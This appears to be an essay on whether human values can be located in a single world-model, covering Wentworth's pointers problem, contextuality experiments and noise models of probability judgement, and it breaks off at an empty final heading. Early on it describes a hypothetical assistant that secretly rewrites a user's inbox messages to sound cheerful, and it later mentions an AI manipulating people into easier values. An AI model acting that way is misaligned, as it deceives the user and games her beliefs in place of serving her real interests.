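# Incoherent human cognition and the search for a single human world-model

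## What does it mean to say that human values are about variables in a world-model?

A world-model is whatever a person uses to predict and explain the world. We can picture it as a set of variables, such as tomorrow's weather or a colleague's mood, and the relations between them. World-models matter in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, because much of what people want concerns things that nobody observes directly. For example, a parent wants a child to be safe, not just to receive messages saying so. To act on that wish, an AI needs some account of what the wish is about. One natural answer is a variable in the parent's world-model.

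That account treats each person as having one model, which is hard to reconcile with many findings in psychology. People's judgements shift with the wording of a question, their beliefs conflict, they seem to reason about the same subject differently on different occasions, and the probabilities they state often break the laws of probability. So a person may have no single model, or several models may fit the same person equally well.

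Take Ana, who cares whether an old friend in another country is happy. She never observes the happiness itself. She reads messages and infers it. A very small model of her situation has two variables: whether the friend is happy, and whether this week's message is cheerful. The message is an observation. The happiness is a latent variable, meaning a quantity in a model that someone infers from observations and never observes directly. A probability distribution gives a probability to each value that a variable can take, and a joint distribution gives one to every combination of values of several variables. Ana's joint distribution might look like this:

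| | Cheerful message | Gloomy message |
|---|---|---|
| Friend happy | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Friend unhappy | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Everything Ana believes about the two variables follows from these four numbers. Before any message arrives, her probability that the friend is happy is 0.56 + 0.14, or 0.70. After a cheerful message it rises to 0.56 divided by 0.68, or about 0.82, and after a gloomy one it falls to about 0.44.

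A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Suppose Ana's is 1 if the friend is happy and 0 if not. Her expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities, is then her probability that the friend is happy. Now suppose an AI assistant with access to her inbox secretly rewrites every message to sound cheerful. Ana's estimate will be 0.82 every week, though she would go back to 0.70 if she found out about the rewriting. The assistant has raised her estimate without making the friend any happier, and the friend's happiness is what Ana cares about.

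### Wentworth's pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) built a general argument on this gap between a latent variable and a person's estimate of it. He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains an ongoing genocide, but few of its pictures show it. The person gives a low rank to the few that show mass graves, and the AI may conclude that people want genocides to be hidden. More pictures would not solve the problem, because people's values depend on differences between things that look alike, such as a real smile and a fixed grin. A complete inventory of particles would not be the right input either, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

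To state the problem exactly, Wentworth replaces the human with a Bayesian agent, one that holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them on evidence as Ana does. The agent's world-model is a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, over a list of variables *X*. The agent chooses the action *x* that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[ *u*(*X*) | do(*X*ₐ = *x*) ]

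Here *u* is the utility function, E is the expected value, and *X*ₐ is the variable for the agent's own action. The "do" means that the agent works out what would follow if it set *X*ₐ to *x* itself, without treating *x* as evidence about whatever normally causes *x*. If Ana forged a cheerful message from her friend, for example, it would give her no evidence about her friend. Most of the variables in *X* are latent, and *u* depends on their true values, so the agent has only the expectation and may never learn how much utility it obtained. Someone can want a person who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out whether they are.

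The pointers problem is then to say which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world-model, correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model, if any do, and what "correspond" means. The name comes from the fact that these variables feel to the agent like pointers to things in the world. The concept of a tree does refer to a repeating pattern, one that even an alien with a very different model could find and use for prediction, but the concept of a ghost probably refers to nothing. This creates a dilemma for an AI helping the agent. If it plans with the human's model, it inherits the human's errors, but if it plans with a better model of its own, the variables that *u* depends on may not be defined in that model.

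Vanessa Kosoy's review of the post cites a precursor, De Blanc's work on "ontological crisis", in which a single agent replaces its model of the world and has to translate its goals into the new one.

### What the stand-in assumes

Wentworth acknowledges that the Bayesian agent is a theoretical stand-in for a human, and that defining the problem inside one particular model is a drawback. The stand-in has one set of variables, so "my friend's happiness" is the same variable whichever question brings it to mind. It has one joint distribution over those variables and one utility function that takes them as inputs. It also follows causal decision theory (the "do" in the formula) and has a sharp boundary between itself and the world.

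Wentworth offers no evidence that people are like this, but his argument doesn't need any. If the pointers problem arises even for an agent this coherent, human incoherence cannot be its only source. However, a method that finds what such an agent's variables correspond to would not work on a person who has no single set of variables, because it would have nothing to start from.

The set-up does not require the agent to hold the whole model in mind. Wentworth compares the model to a computer program that can generate an endless list but computes each entry only when it is needed. Likewise, if utility *u* is a sum, *f*(*X*₁) + *f*(*X*₂) + *f*(*X*₃) and so on, and a decision affects only *X*₃, the agent can compare its options by *f*(*X*₃) alone. This is how someone can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger. A person who thinks with one fragment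 of a model today and another tomorrow therefore still fits the set-up, as long as the fragments can all belong to one model.

Kosoy objects that real people learn, so they are better seen as having a prior, a starting distribution over many hypotheses about the world. Utility then has to make sense under every one of those hypotheses. She proposes attaching utility to the states of a coarse model and giving each detailed hypothesis a map from its own states to the coarse ones. Ana could entertain several theories of what happiness consists in, as long as each theory determines which of its states count as "friend happy". The person then doesn't need a fixed picture of the details, but still has a single coarse model that never changes.

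### Depression as a summary and as a thing

Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, thought that readers of Wentworth's post were conflating several problems. His discussion relies on Goodhart's law, which here means that an approximate statement of someone's values is rarely good enough once a system optimizes hard for it. Demski separates five problems. First, people cannot evaluate options well enough for their verdicts to serve as the target, so someone has to specify what a better evaluation would be (he calls this the problem of amplified values). Second, designers cannot write out human values in full, so they need a small specification that leads a system to learn the rest. Third, the available data may not be enough to identify the right values. Fourth, even a perfect description of those values would use human variables, which an AI's model may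 lack. Fifth, an AI still unsure of people's values may gain by manipulating people into values that are easier to satisfy. Demski thinks Wentworth's post is mainly about the mismatch of variables but also involves amplified values.

His example of the mismatch is depression. People speak of it as one hidden condition that causes low mood, bad sleep and exhaustion. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* (2015) traces this way of thinking to infectious disease, where a measles infection does cause the symptoms of measles. *Mental disorders as networks of problems* (2016) reviews the rival view that the symptoms cause one another, as when fatigue leads to insomnia and insomnia leads to trouble concentrating. On that view, the disorder is the interacting symptoms themselves, with no hidden condition behind them.

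Demski illustrates the contrast with two graphs of the same five observed variables. One graph links every variable to every other, while the other adds a latent variable that accounts for all the correlations. The second graph may fit as well or better, take less space to describe, and need less computation, which are good practical reasons to prefer it. But someone who treats the latent variable as part of the world holds an extra belief. If the observed variables are symptoms and the latent variable is depression, that person thinks it is logically possible for the depression to differ while all five symptoms stay the same. A latent variable can thus be a convenient summary or a claim about what exists, and people who adopt it for convenience may come to care about it as a real thing.

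A good statistical fit does not show which of the two it is. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* notes that the two kinds of model are mathematically equivalent but give radically different pictures of the condition, and it denies that the equivalence settles the matter. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden cite a demonstration that the results of people tossing coins, scored as if they were answers to test items, perfectly fit a standard model in which a latent trait determines the answers, even though no trait determines how the coins land. They nonetheless hold that using such models commits a researcher to real latent variables. A tester who judges John more intelligent than Jane can be mistaken only if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent.

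They are writing about variables that scientists use to explain differences between people, not variables in one person's head, but the point also applies to Wentworth's agent. An agent can care about the true value of a latent variable, rather than its own estimate, only if the variable has a true value. If depression is only a summary of symptoms, its true value is whatever the symptoms add up to, and an AI that has dealt with the symptoms has also dealt with the depression.

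Demski then asks how an AI that understood every symptom and every link, but had no variable for depression, could help people who want to be rid of it. It should not try to convince them that the depression has gone, or fall back on their cruder model, which would make it worse at helping them. He argues that a patient can trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are above their own, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. The patient needs to believe that the psychiatrist's estimates track the truth, not that they match the patient's own. Demski wants an AI to use models that are better in this sense, by human standards.

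Those standards do not always provide an answer. Demski imagines people who are honest, work hard and refuse to murder relatives, all to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that ghosts do not exist, they might keep their values and drop the explanation, abandon everything the ghosts had justified, or reconsider each value separately. If their present beliefs determine which they would do, and they would trust the result, an AI only has to learn which it is. The problem is harder if they would not trust their own reaction, because studying their present model more carefully does not tell the AI what to do.

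### Coherence and the betting argument

Degrees of belief are coherent when they obey the laws of probability, so that a single probability distribution can produce them all. The three basic laws are that every probability lies between 0 and 1, that a logical truth has probability 1, and that if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

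The usual argument for coherence concerns betting. Suppose Ana believes to degree 0.51 that her friend is happy, and also to degree 0.51 that her friend is not happy. If she will pay 51 cents for a bet on either claim that returns $1 if the claim is true, a bookmaker can sell her both bets. She has then paid $1.02 for a certain $1, as in the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on Dutch book arguments. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, and Bruno de Finetti supplied the terms "coherent" and "incoherent". The encyclopedia's main entry, *Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the two theorems behind the argument. If betting rates break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those rates guarantees a loss to one side, and if they obey the laws, no such set exists, given suitable limits on which bets count.

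The argument has well-known gaps. Ana can decline to bet, and a generous bookmaker could reverse the bets and guarantee her a profit. It also seems reasonable for someone who can't tell whether a complicated formula is a logical truth to be half confident of it, although the laws of probability require full confidence if it is. Even without these gaps, the argument would show only how people ought to arrange their beliefs, and would give no reason to think that anyone does so. Coherent beliefs can also be inaccurate, as when someone firmly believes in ghosts.

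### Existence, uniqueness and discovery

In his set-up, Wentworth assumes there is a model for the pointers to start from. Whether one exists is partly a factual question about whether a single set of variables and a single joint distribution underlie what people say and do, even if their answers are noisy or distorted. Charlie Steiner raises this doubt about values in a comment on Demski's post. He finds it odd to speak of an "approximate value function" if there is nothing specific for it to approximate, and he takes human values to be fuzzy from the start, with precision as the special case.

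Even if one world-model accounts for a person's behaviour, another with different latent variables can account for it too. Stuart Armstrong has argued that even a preference for simple explanations does not single out the right values. For example, Ana's behaviour might fit both a model in which she cares about her friend's happiness and one in which she cares about being a loyal friend. An AI that acts on the first model may do things that conflict with the values in the second.

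Even if a person's utility function is unique, we may not be able to discover it. Leonard Savage's representation theorem, a classic result in decision theory, recovers a single utility function from an agent's choices, but only if the agent chooses among all possible ways of assigning outcomes to states of the world. As Demski observes, many of these assignments are nonsense, such as one that assigns a pleasant dinner with a friend to a state in which the friend is dead. People never face such choices, and the choices they do face leave much about their values undetermined. For example, Wentworth notes that a person may care a great deal about the happiness of others without ever showing it in their actions, because those actions will never noticeably affect it. Introspection can reveal some of what behaviour doesn't, though he expects it to be incomplete and not fully reliable.

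## When can one latent-variable model account for all of a person's answers?

Whether one model lies behind everything a person says is easiest to settle when the person gives only yes-or-no answers. Suppose someone asks Ana every Sunday whether her friend's work is going well and whether her friend's home life is going well. Her two answers agree more often than they would by chance. One explanation is that both depend on a latent variable, her overall impression of the friend's week. If that impression explains all of the agreement, then among weeks with the same impression, her answer about work doesn't help predict her answer about home. That is, the two answers are conditionally independent given the impression.

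Suppes and Zanotti (1981) proved in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* that some latent variable makes a finite set of yes-or-no answers conditionally independent if and only if the answers have a joint distribution.

Both halves of the proof are short. Suppose first that there is a latent variable λ of the right kind. For each value of λ, multiply the probabilities of the separate answers to get the probability of a complete list of answers, and then average over the values of λ:

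P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = Σ P(λ) · P(*x*₁ | λ) · … · P(*x*ₙ | λ)

The result is a joint distribution. Conversely, suppose a joint distribution exists. With *n* questions there are 2ⁿ possible lists of answers, so let λ be the list that occurs. Given λ, every answer is certain and therefore independent of the others.

When a person answers every question at one sitting, a joint distribution always exists, because we can count how often each complete set of answers occurs. The theorem can therefore rule something out only when the questions are never all asked together. Suppes (1988) points out in *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time* that most tests and surveys ask all their questions together by design.

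### Three questions, two at a time

Suppose there is a third question, whether the friend is sleeping well, and Ana hears only two of the three each Sunday, picked at random. Over a long period, she says yes to each question half the time, regardless of which other question she hears with it. But for each of the three pairs, her two answers match in only 20% of the weeks when she hears that pair.

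No joint distribution can produce these figures. Any list of three yes-or-no answers contains at least one matching pair, because only two answers are possible. If a joint distribution existed, the three matching rates would add up to the average number of matching pairs per list. They would therefore total at least 100%, but they total 60%.

Suppes and Zanotti give the general condition for three questions that each get yes half the time. If yes is coded as +1 and no as −1, the correlation between two answers is the average of their product. A joint distribution exists if and only if the three correlations add up to at least −1 and no more than 1 plus twice the smallest of them. Each pair of Ana's answers matches 20% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, so her three correlations add up to −1.8, below the lower limit. The upper limit implies that if her answers about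 work and home match 90% of the time, and so do her answers about home and sleep, then her answers about work and sleep must match at least 80% of the time.

We can also measure how far the model fails. Suppose Ana used a fixed list of answers in some share of weeks and did something else in the rest. Each fixed list contributes at least one match, but her matches total only 0.6, so fixed lists can account for at most 60% of her behaviour. Physicists call the remaining 40%, which no model of this sort can reproduce, the contextual fraction.

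Ana could answer this way for ordinary reasons. She might form an impression on whichever question comes first and then lean the other way on the second, because she thinks people who do well at work neglect their homes and their sleep. The figures rule out a latent variable that fixes her answer to each question regardless of the question paired with it. This result goes back to the philosopher Arthur Fine. *Relating Causal and Probabilistic Approaches to Contextuality* (Jones, 2019) presents it alongside a more permissive result, that a causal model with a latent variable exists for any data if the context may also affect the answers.

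### Two ways in which existence is cheap

Suppes and Zanotti's own construction shows how little a latent variable can explain. Their λ is just the list of the person's answers, so it accounts for the answers only because it contains them. With 20 yes-or-no questions, it has over a million possible values. Suppes and Zanotti call the variable artificial and see little scientific interest in it.

A latent-variable model becomes testable when the latent variable is restricted. Suppes considers two interchangeable answers, where yes-then-no is as likely as no-then-yes, and requires the latent variable to affect both equally. If *m*(λ) is the average answer to either question at a given λ, the covariance of the two answers equals the variance of *m*(λ). Variance cannot be negative, so a negative correlation between the answers refutes the model. Suppes also reports a broader theorem by Holland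 and Rosenbaum. If λ is a single number, the answers are independent given λ, and a higher λ never makes yes less likely, then all the answers must be positively associated, even within groups of people who gave similar answers to other questions.

Relabeling the variables also guarantees that a joint distribution exists. Dzhafarov and Kon (2017), in *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables*, argue that the conditions under which someone gives an answer are part of what identifies the variable. On this view, Ana's answer about home life is one variable when the other question is about work and a different variable when the other question is about sleep. Her three questions become six variables, each belonging to one pair. Multiplying the observed distributions of the three pairs gives a joint distribution over all six that reproduces every pair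 exactly, whatever the data. Dzhafarov and Kon compare the original impossibility to that of finding four numbers with *a* = *b*, *b* = *c*, *c* = *d* and *d* = *a* + 1, which nobody takes as a failure of arithmetic.

Relabelling the variables is a sound defence of probability theory, but it doesn't help with the pointers problem. Ana cares about her friend's home life. The relabelled model has one variable for home-life-beside-work and another for home-life-beside-sleep, and neither is what she cares about.

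A useful model therefore needs few variables, and they must stay the same across contexts. Take ten yes-or-no questions, which make 45 pairs. A separate table for each pair needs three free numbers, or 135 in total, and an observer could not predict the last table from the other 44. A model with one two-valued latent variable needs 21 numbers, one for the latent variable and two for each question. An observer could estimate these from some of the pairs and test the model by predicting the others.

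Only the latent variables have to be stable, not the answers. A person might have a fixed model but a readout (the process that turns the model's contents into an answer) that depends on the wording or the neighbouring question. Such a model is still informative if the readout follows a simple rule. If the readout is unrestricted, Jones's result applies and the model can fit any set of answers.

### Contextuality-by-Default

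Real answers, unlike Ana's, are almost never yes equally often in every context. In one experiment by Aerts, Gabora and Sozzo, people chose between two animals and also between two animal sounds. They picked the tiger over the cat 86% of the time when the sounds were growling and whinnying, but only 23% when the sounds were snorting and meowing. The test for three questions above assumes that each answer has the same distribution in every context, so it doesn't apply when the change is this large.

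Ehtibar Dzhafarov, Janne Kujala and their colleagues have developed a theory for such cases since 2014, called Contextuality-by-Default. *Contextuality in Random Variables* (Dzhafarov, Kujala and Cervantes, 2026) gives its current form. The analyst treats the answers to one question in two contexts as two variables, as Dzhafarov and Kon do, and works out the most often they could agree, given how often each is yes. If the rates of yes are *p* and *q*, this maximum is 1 − |*p* − *q*|, which is 0.37 for the tiger. The analyst then looks for one joint distribution that reproduces all the observed pairs and reaches all of these maxima. If there is one, the shifts in the rates account for all the dependence on context, and the theory attributes it to "direct influence". Otherwise, the data are "contextual" in the theory's strong sense.

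For questions arranged in a ring, where each shares one context with each of its two neighbours, there is a formula. The data are contextual if and only if this excess is above zero:

excess = *s* − (*n* − 2) − Δ

Here *n* is the number of questions, and *s* is the largest total that can be reached by adding up the correlations for the *n* pairs after reversing the signs of an odd number of them. Δ measures direct influence and is twice the sum of the changes in each question's rate of yes between its two contexts. For Ana, *s* is 1.8 and Δ is 0, so her excess is 1.8 − 1 − 0, or 0.8. If her rates of yes had shifted between contexts by a total of 40 percentage points over the three questions, with the same correlations, Δ would have been 0.8 and direct influence would have been enough to account for her answers.

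Jones showed that if data are judged contextual, every causal model of them contains hidden influences, in which a change of context turns some yeses into noes and some noes into yeses. Supporters of the theory regard such influences as a kind of conspiracy and prefer not to assume them. This may be reasonable in physics, but it seems much less so in psychology, where Ana's habit of leaning the other way on the second question is a quite ordinary hidden influence.

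Yearsley and Halliwell (2019), in *Contextuality in Human Decision Making in the Presence of Direct Influences*, press this objection. They imagine two coins that each land heads half the time, whether tossed together or apart, but always land the same way when tossed together. Each coin's average stays the same even though one coin affects the other. Physicists can sometimes rule out such effects because no signal could travel fast enough between two measurements. Psychologists have no comparable principle, and Yearsley and Halliwell suspect that no psychological data could rule out such effects. *Context and Complementarity* (2025) also judges the two kinds of dependence hard to separate by experiment, because experimenters can't control the brain's own signalling.

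This dispute is partly about words, because Dzhafarov and colleagues define direct influence as a change in the distribution of answers and regard contextuality as a mathematical property with no causal explanation. But it matters here because a finding of contextuality does not rule out a stable latent model whose readout depends on context.

### The Snow Queen experiment

For several years, every analysis of human data under this theory found no contextuality. Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, examined 73 pairs of survey questions that people had answered in both orders. Direct influence was enough to explain the answers to 67 pairs. Five of the other six results could be explained by chance, and the researchers gave little weight to the last, since 73 tests at the 1% level are more likely than not to produce at least one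 false alarm. Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2016), in *Exploration of Contextuality in a Psychophysical Double-Detection Experiment*, found no contextuality in a perception task either. It began to look as if human behaviour might never be contextual in this sense.

Judging by the formula, this is because direct influence in people is large, so the correlations have to be very strong to exceed it. Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017), in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, designed an experiment around this idea. They recruited people online, and 1,799 completed the task. Each read a short description of four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story. Gerda is beautiful and kind, the Snow Queen is beautiful and evil, the old Finn woman is unattractive and kind, and the Troll is unattractive and evil. Each person then saw one of four contexts and chose one of two characters and one of two traits,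 so that the trait fitted the character.

| Characters offered | Traits offered | Respondents | Most common correct answer | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerda or the Troll | beautiful or unattractive | 447 | Gerda, beautiful | 88.7% |
| Gerda or the Troll | kind or evil | 453 | Gerda, kind | 84.1% |
| Snow Queen or old Finn woman | beautiful or unattractive | 446 | Snow Queen, beautiful | 83.7% |
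| Snow Queen or old Finn woman | kind or evil | 453 | Snow Queen, evil | 62.6% |

A person can't give one fixed response to each of the four choices and still follow the story. Suppose someone always picks Gerda over the Troll. They must then pick "beautiful" to fit Gerda, the Snow Queen over the old Finn woman to fit "beautiful", and "evil" to fit the Snow Queen. But "evil" fits the Troll and not Gerda.

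Among correct answers the four correlations are perfect, so *s* has its highest possible value, 4. The rates shifted by 5 percentage points for Gerda, 21 for the Snow Queen, 5 for "beautiful" and 47 for "kind", so Δ is about 1.55. The excess, 4 − 2 − Δ, is 0.452, with a 99.99% confidence interval from 0.226 to 0.668. More than 8% of respondents gave a pair that did not fit the story. With their answers included, the excess falls to 0.279, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.506.

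Cervantes and Dzhafarov considered whether the design itself forces this result and found that it does not. If each share had differed by 7 percentage points in the least favourable direction, the excess would have been just below zero. When they simulated random shares for the four contexts, about two-thirds of the simulated experiments were noncontextual.

### What the result says about the respondents

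Each respondent gave only one pair of answers, so nobody contradicted themselves. The experimenters assigned people to contexts at random, so if every respondent had a settled answer to each of the four choices, whichever choice it was paired with, the group's answers would have a joint distribution and the rates would differ between contexts only by chance. The 47-point shift in "kind" is enough to show that some respondents would have answered differently in another context, and it suggests that roughly half of all respondents would have switched on that choice alone.

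But we should expect this, because "kind or evil" described different characters in different contexts. Someone choosing between Gerda and the Troll used it to describe one of those two, while someone choosing between the Snow Queen and the old Finn woman used it to describe one of them. The relevant beliefs, such as that Gerda is kind and that the Snow Queen is evil, are consistent with each other, and they were the same in all four contexts because the experimenters had printed them on the screen.

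A single model can therefore account for the whole experiment by combining the story's table of characters and traits with the respondent's preferences among answers. People chose the Snow Queen often when they could call her beautiful and less often when they had to call her evil, perhaps only because they prefer pleasant descriptions. The analysis shows that the four *choices* are not the variables of such a model. Cervantes and Dzhafarov do not claim that people's beliefs about the story conflict, and they report a remark by the psychologist Jerome Busemeyer that the "respondents" in such a design need not be people.

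### Meals for Alice

Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues followed this up in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (2018), with six experiments and 6,192 participants. In the first, a fictional Alice is ordering two courses from a starter, a main course and a dessert, and wants one to be high in calories and the other low. Each participant saw two of the three courses and advised her. Three more experiments had the same structure, with clothes, presents or physical exercises in place of food, and the last two used four choices in a ring. Five of the six experiments gave contextual results, with excesses from 0.758 to 1.548. The other, about matching the colours of shapes, gave −0.984.

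These are much larger than the Snow Queen figures, but the software rejected any pair of answers that broke Alice's rule. In the first four experiments, the two answers in a pair were therefore always opposite, whatever participants thought, and the excess is 2 minus the direct influence. Shavit (2026), in *Binding-Motivated Contextuality*, points out that in designs like this a person who answers at random gets the highest possible score. He finds the same flaw in seven of the eight published forced-choice data sets that he recomputes. Basieva and colleagues had noted that contextuality in their design is greatest when opinion is evenly divided in every context, and disappears when everyone agrees.

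Shavit also proves that when three options are compared in pairs, data of this kind are contextual exactly when a mixture of fixed rankings can reproduce them, apart from borderline cases. This changes what the first four experiments mean for the search for a single model.

When choosing Alice's meals, participants gave her the rich main course about 65% of the time, whether the other course was the starter or the dessert. They gave her the rich starter about 35% of the time in both of its contexts. They chose the rich dessert 65% of the time beside a starter but only 34% beside a main course. Treated as three separate preferences for rich or light food, these answers have no joint distribution. But a single latent variable can account for them if each participant has a fixed ranking of which course they would most like to be rich, and applies it to whichever two courses they see. If 30%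 of participants rank the main course first, then dessert, then the starter, and the other 70% are spread evenly over all six possible rankings, the higher-ranked course in each pair is the rich one 65% of the time, almost exactly as observed.

So a simple latent variable, a ranking that stays the same in every context, does account for the answers. A search that considered only "rich or light?" for each course would miss it. Contextuality in these data is evidence against one choice of variables. Dzhafarov and colleagues accept more generally that one situation allows several mathematical descriptions, some of which may be contextual while others are not.

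Basieva and colleagues offer a different latent model of the same data. In their model, each participant has a definite answer in mind for all three courses and reports the two relevant answers if Alice's rule allows them. Otherwise, the participant picks one of the two permitted pairs at random. The model fits the first four experiments perfectly, but it uses seven adjustable numbers to match three observed ones, so the fit is no evidence for it. The model does show that people with a definite answer to every question can still give contextual answers, because how they report those answers can depend on context.

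### Tests within one person

All of these experiments pool answers from many people. To apply the analysis to one person, an experimenter has to ask that person the same questions many times in different contexts. But people remember their answers, and may repeat them for consistency or vary them out of boredom. Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2018), in *True Contextuality in a Psychophysical Experiment*, avoided this problem by using stimuli that nobody could remember. Three observers, one of them Cervantes, looked at two circles on a screen and reported whether the dot in each was in the centre or slightly to the left, right, top or bottom. Each observer did at least 20 half-hour sessions of about 380 trials. By this analysis, all three observers' answers were contextual.

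This is the closest thing to a result about a single mind, but it doesn't generalize well to beliefs or values, because the task concerns a displacement of four pixels. The finding of contextuality also depends on a convention of the theory, which treats every way of sorting the five possible reports into two groups as a separate yes-or-no question. Under that convention, the data count as contextual whenever, for the same dot position, a change of context makes at least two of the five reports more common and at least two others less common. Ordinary shifts in how often people give each report can meet this condition. The earlier perception task had only two possible reports, and direct influence was enough to explain its results.

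Shavit proposes a better test for individuals. Each person would make two separate judgements about every pair of stimuli, comparing each stimulus with an outside standard instead of with the other. The response format would then no longer force the two answers to differ, and random answers would count as noncontextual. In the absence of direct influence, three questions would count as contextual only if the correlations in the pairs averaged below −1/3, which for Ana's questions would mean an average matching rate below one in three. He would also test whether people's scores on a perception task correlate with their scores on a judgement task. He has simulated the study but not yet run it. Even if the result were positive, people might still keep one standard in mind and let the neighbouring stimulus change how they apply it.

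## Do incoherent probability judgements rule out a coherent model underneath?

Someone who only answers yes or no reveals a probability over many answers. When people state probabilities as numbers, we can check immediately whether those numbers obey the laws of probability, and people break several of those laws.

The best-known case is the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983. They described a woman called Linda as single, outspoken, bright and concerned about social justice. People typically rated it more likely that Linda was a feminist and a bank teller than that she was a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments that spelled out the intended meaning, in case people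 were taking "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist", which would make their answer no mistake. In most of these experiments, people still made the error.

The disjunction fallacy is the same mistake with "or". People judge "A or B" to be less likely than A alone, although "A or B" is true whenever A is.

The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. People usually follow this rule when they give numbers, but perhaps only because they know it. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* (Windschitl, 2000) describes experiments with a raffle in which the participant holds 22 tickets and other people hold 56. Participants gave much the same probability of winning whether one rival held many of the 56 tickets or several rivals held equal shares. But their decisions and their non-numerical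 ratings of certainty depended on how the other tickets were spread. People can therefore give coherent numbers by doing arithmetic, even when their feelings of confidence are less coherent.

### Coherent beliefs, misread at random

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed that people's beliefs are coherent and that the errors arise when people consult them. In their model, called probability theory plus noise, a person estimates a probability by recalling or imagining instances and counting how often the event happens. The counting is unreliable. With some small probability *d*, the person counts an instance of A as an instance of not-A, or the reverse. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, give the resulting average estimate, where P(A) is the person's underlying belief:

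average estimate of A = (1 − 2*d*) · P(A) + *d*

If *d* is 0.1, a belief of 0.05 produces an average estimate of 0.14, and a belief of 0.95 produces 0.86. Estimates move towards 0.5, which matches people's well-known tendency to avoid extreme probabilities.

Costello and Watts saw that some combinations of estimates should be free of this distortion. For any coherent beliefs,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

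If we replace each belief with its average estimate, the four beliefs, all multiplied by 1 − 2*d*, still come to zero, and so do the remaining terms, *d* + *d* − *d* − *d*. The noise does not cancel in other combinations, such as P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A). This is also zero for coherent beliefs, but it has two plus signs and one minus sign, so the estimates should come to *d* on average.

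| Combination that coherent beliefs make zero | Average under the noise model | Result in experiments before 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | Zero on average across events |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | *d* | Reliably different from zero |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 2*d* | Reliably different from zero |
| P(A given B) · P(B) − P(B given A) · P(A) | 0 | Almost always zero |
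| P(A given B) · P(B) + P(A given not B) · P(not B) − P(A) | 0 | Almost always zero |

This pattern is good evidence for something coherent underneath, because unrelated rules of thumb would not be expected to produce zeros in just these places. However, Zhu and colleagues note that the first combination departs predictably from zero for particular pairs of events.

Misreading at a constant rate does not change which of two average estimates is higher, so it cannot make people commit the conjunction fallacy on average. A person's individual answers can still be in the wrong order, because they draw new instances for each question. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, review evidence that people give different probabilities for the same event on different occasions, even when they have learned nothing in between. To explain why the fallacy is so common, Costello and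 Watts assume that people misread conjunctions and disjunctions more often than single events. For example, someone might give a probability of 0.10 to Linda being a bank teller and 0.08 to her being a feminist bank teller if they misread nothing. If they misread 10% of instances when judging the first and 20% when judging the second, their average estimates are 0.18 for bank teller and 0.25 for feminist bank teller.

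### A few samples and a prior

Zhu and colleagues also assume coherent beliefs, but their model, the Bayesian sampler, doesn't involve misreading. The person counts correctly but has only a few instances to count. Their example is a coconut shy, a fairground game in which players throw balls to knock coconuts off sticks. Suppose you remember a single throw, which hit the coconut and knocked it off. If you report raw proportions, you will say that a throw is certain both to hit the coconut and to knock it off. These estimates are coherent, but one throw is too little evidence to justify them.

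It is wiser to combine the count with a prior over how likely events tend to be. In the Bayesian sampler, this amounts to adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to *N* real instances:

estimate = (successes + β) / (*N* + 2β)

With one remembered throw and β = 1, the estimate for a hit is (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 2/3. The estimate for a hit that knocks the coconut off is also 2/3. For a hit that leaves it standing, which you have never seen, the estimate is (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 1/3. These last two events are the only ways to hit the coconut, so their probabilities should add up to 2/3, but they add up to 1. Your estimates are incoherent even though you counted correctly and used a reasonable prior.

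Zhu and colleagues think the adjustment is worthwhile despite the incoherence it introduces, because the adjusted estimates are more accurate on average if the prior is roughly right. Even without the adjustment, someone who draws new samples for each question would rarely give coherent answers.

On average, the formula gives the same estimates as misreading at a rate *d* = β / (*N* + 2β), so the two models make the same predictions for the first three rows of the table. The Bayesian sampler explains the conjunction fallacy by assuming that people draw fewer samples for conjunctions because they have to check two facts in each sample. The models differ on conditional probabilities, and Zhu and colleagues report that the Bayesian sampler did better on these in two new experiments. *The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026) shows that the models also differ on how much estimates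 should vary around their average.

Neither correction would help if the instances that come to mind are a biased selection. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "-ing", or would have "n" as the sixth letter. People gave higher numbers for "-ing", although every such word also has "n" in sixth place, because words ending in "-ing" are easier to think of. Here the wording of the question affects which part of their knowledge people consult, before they count anything.

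### Answers that change the state of mind

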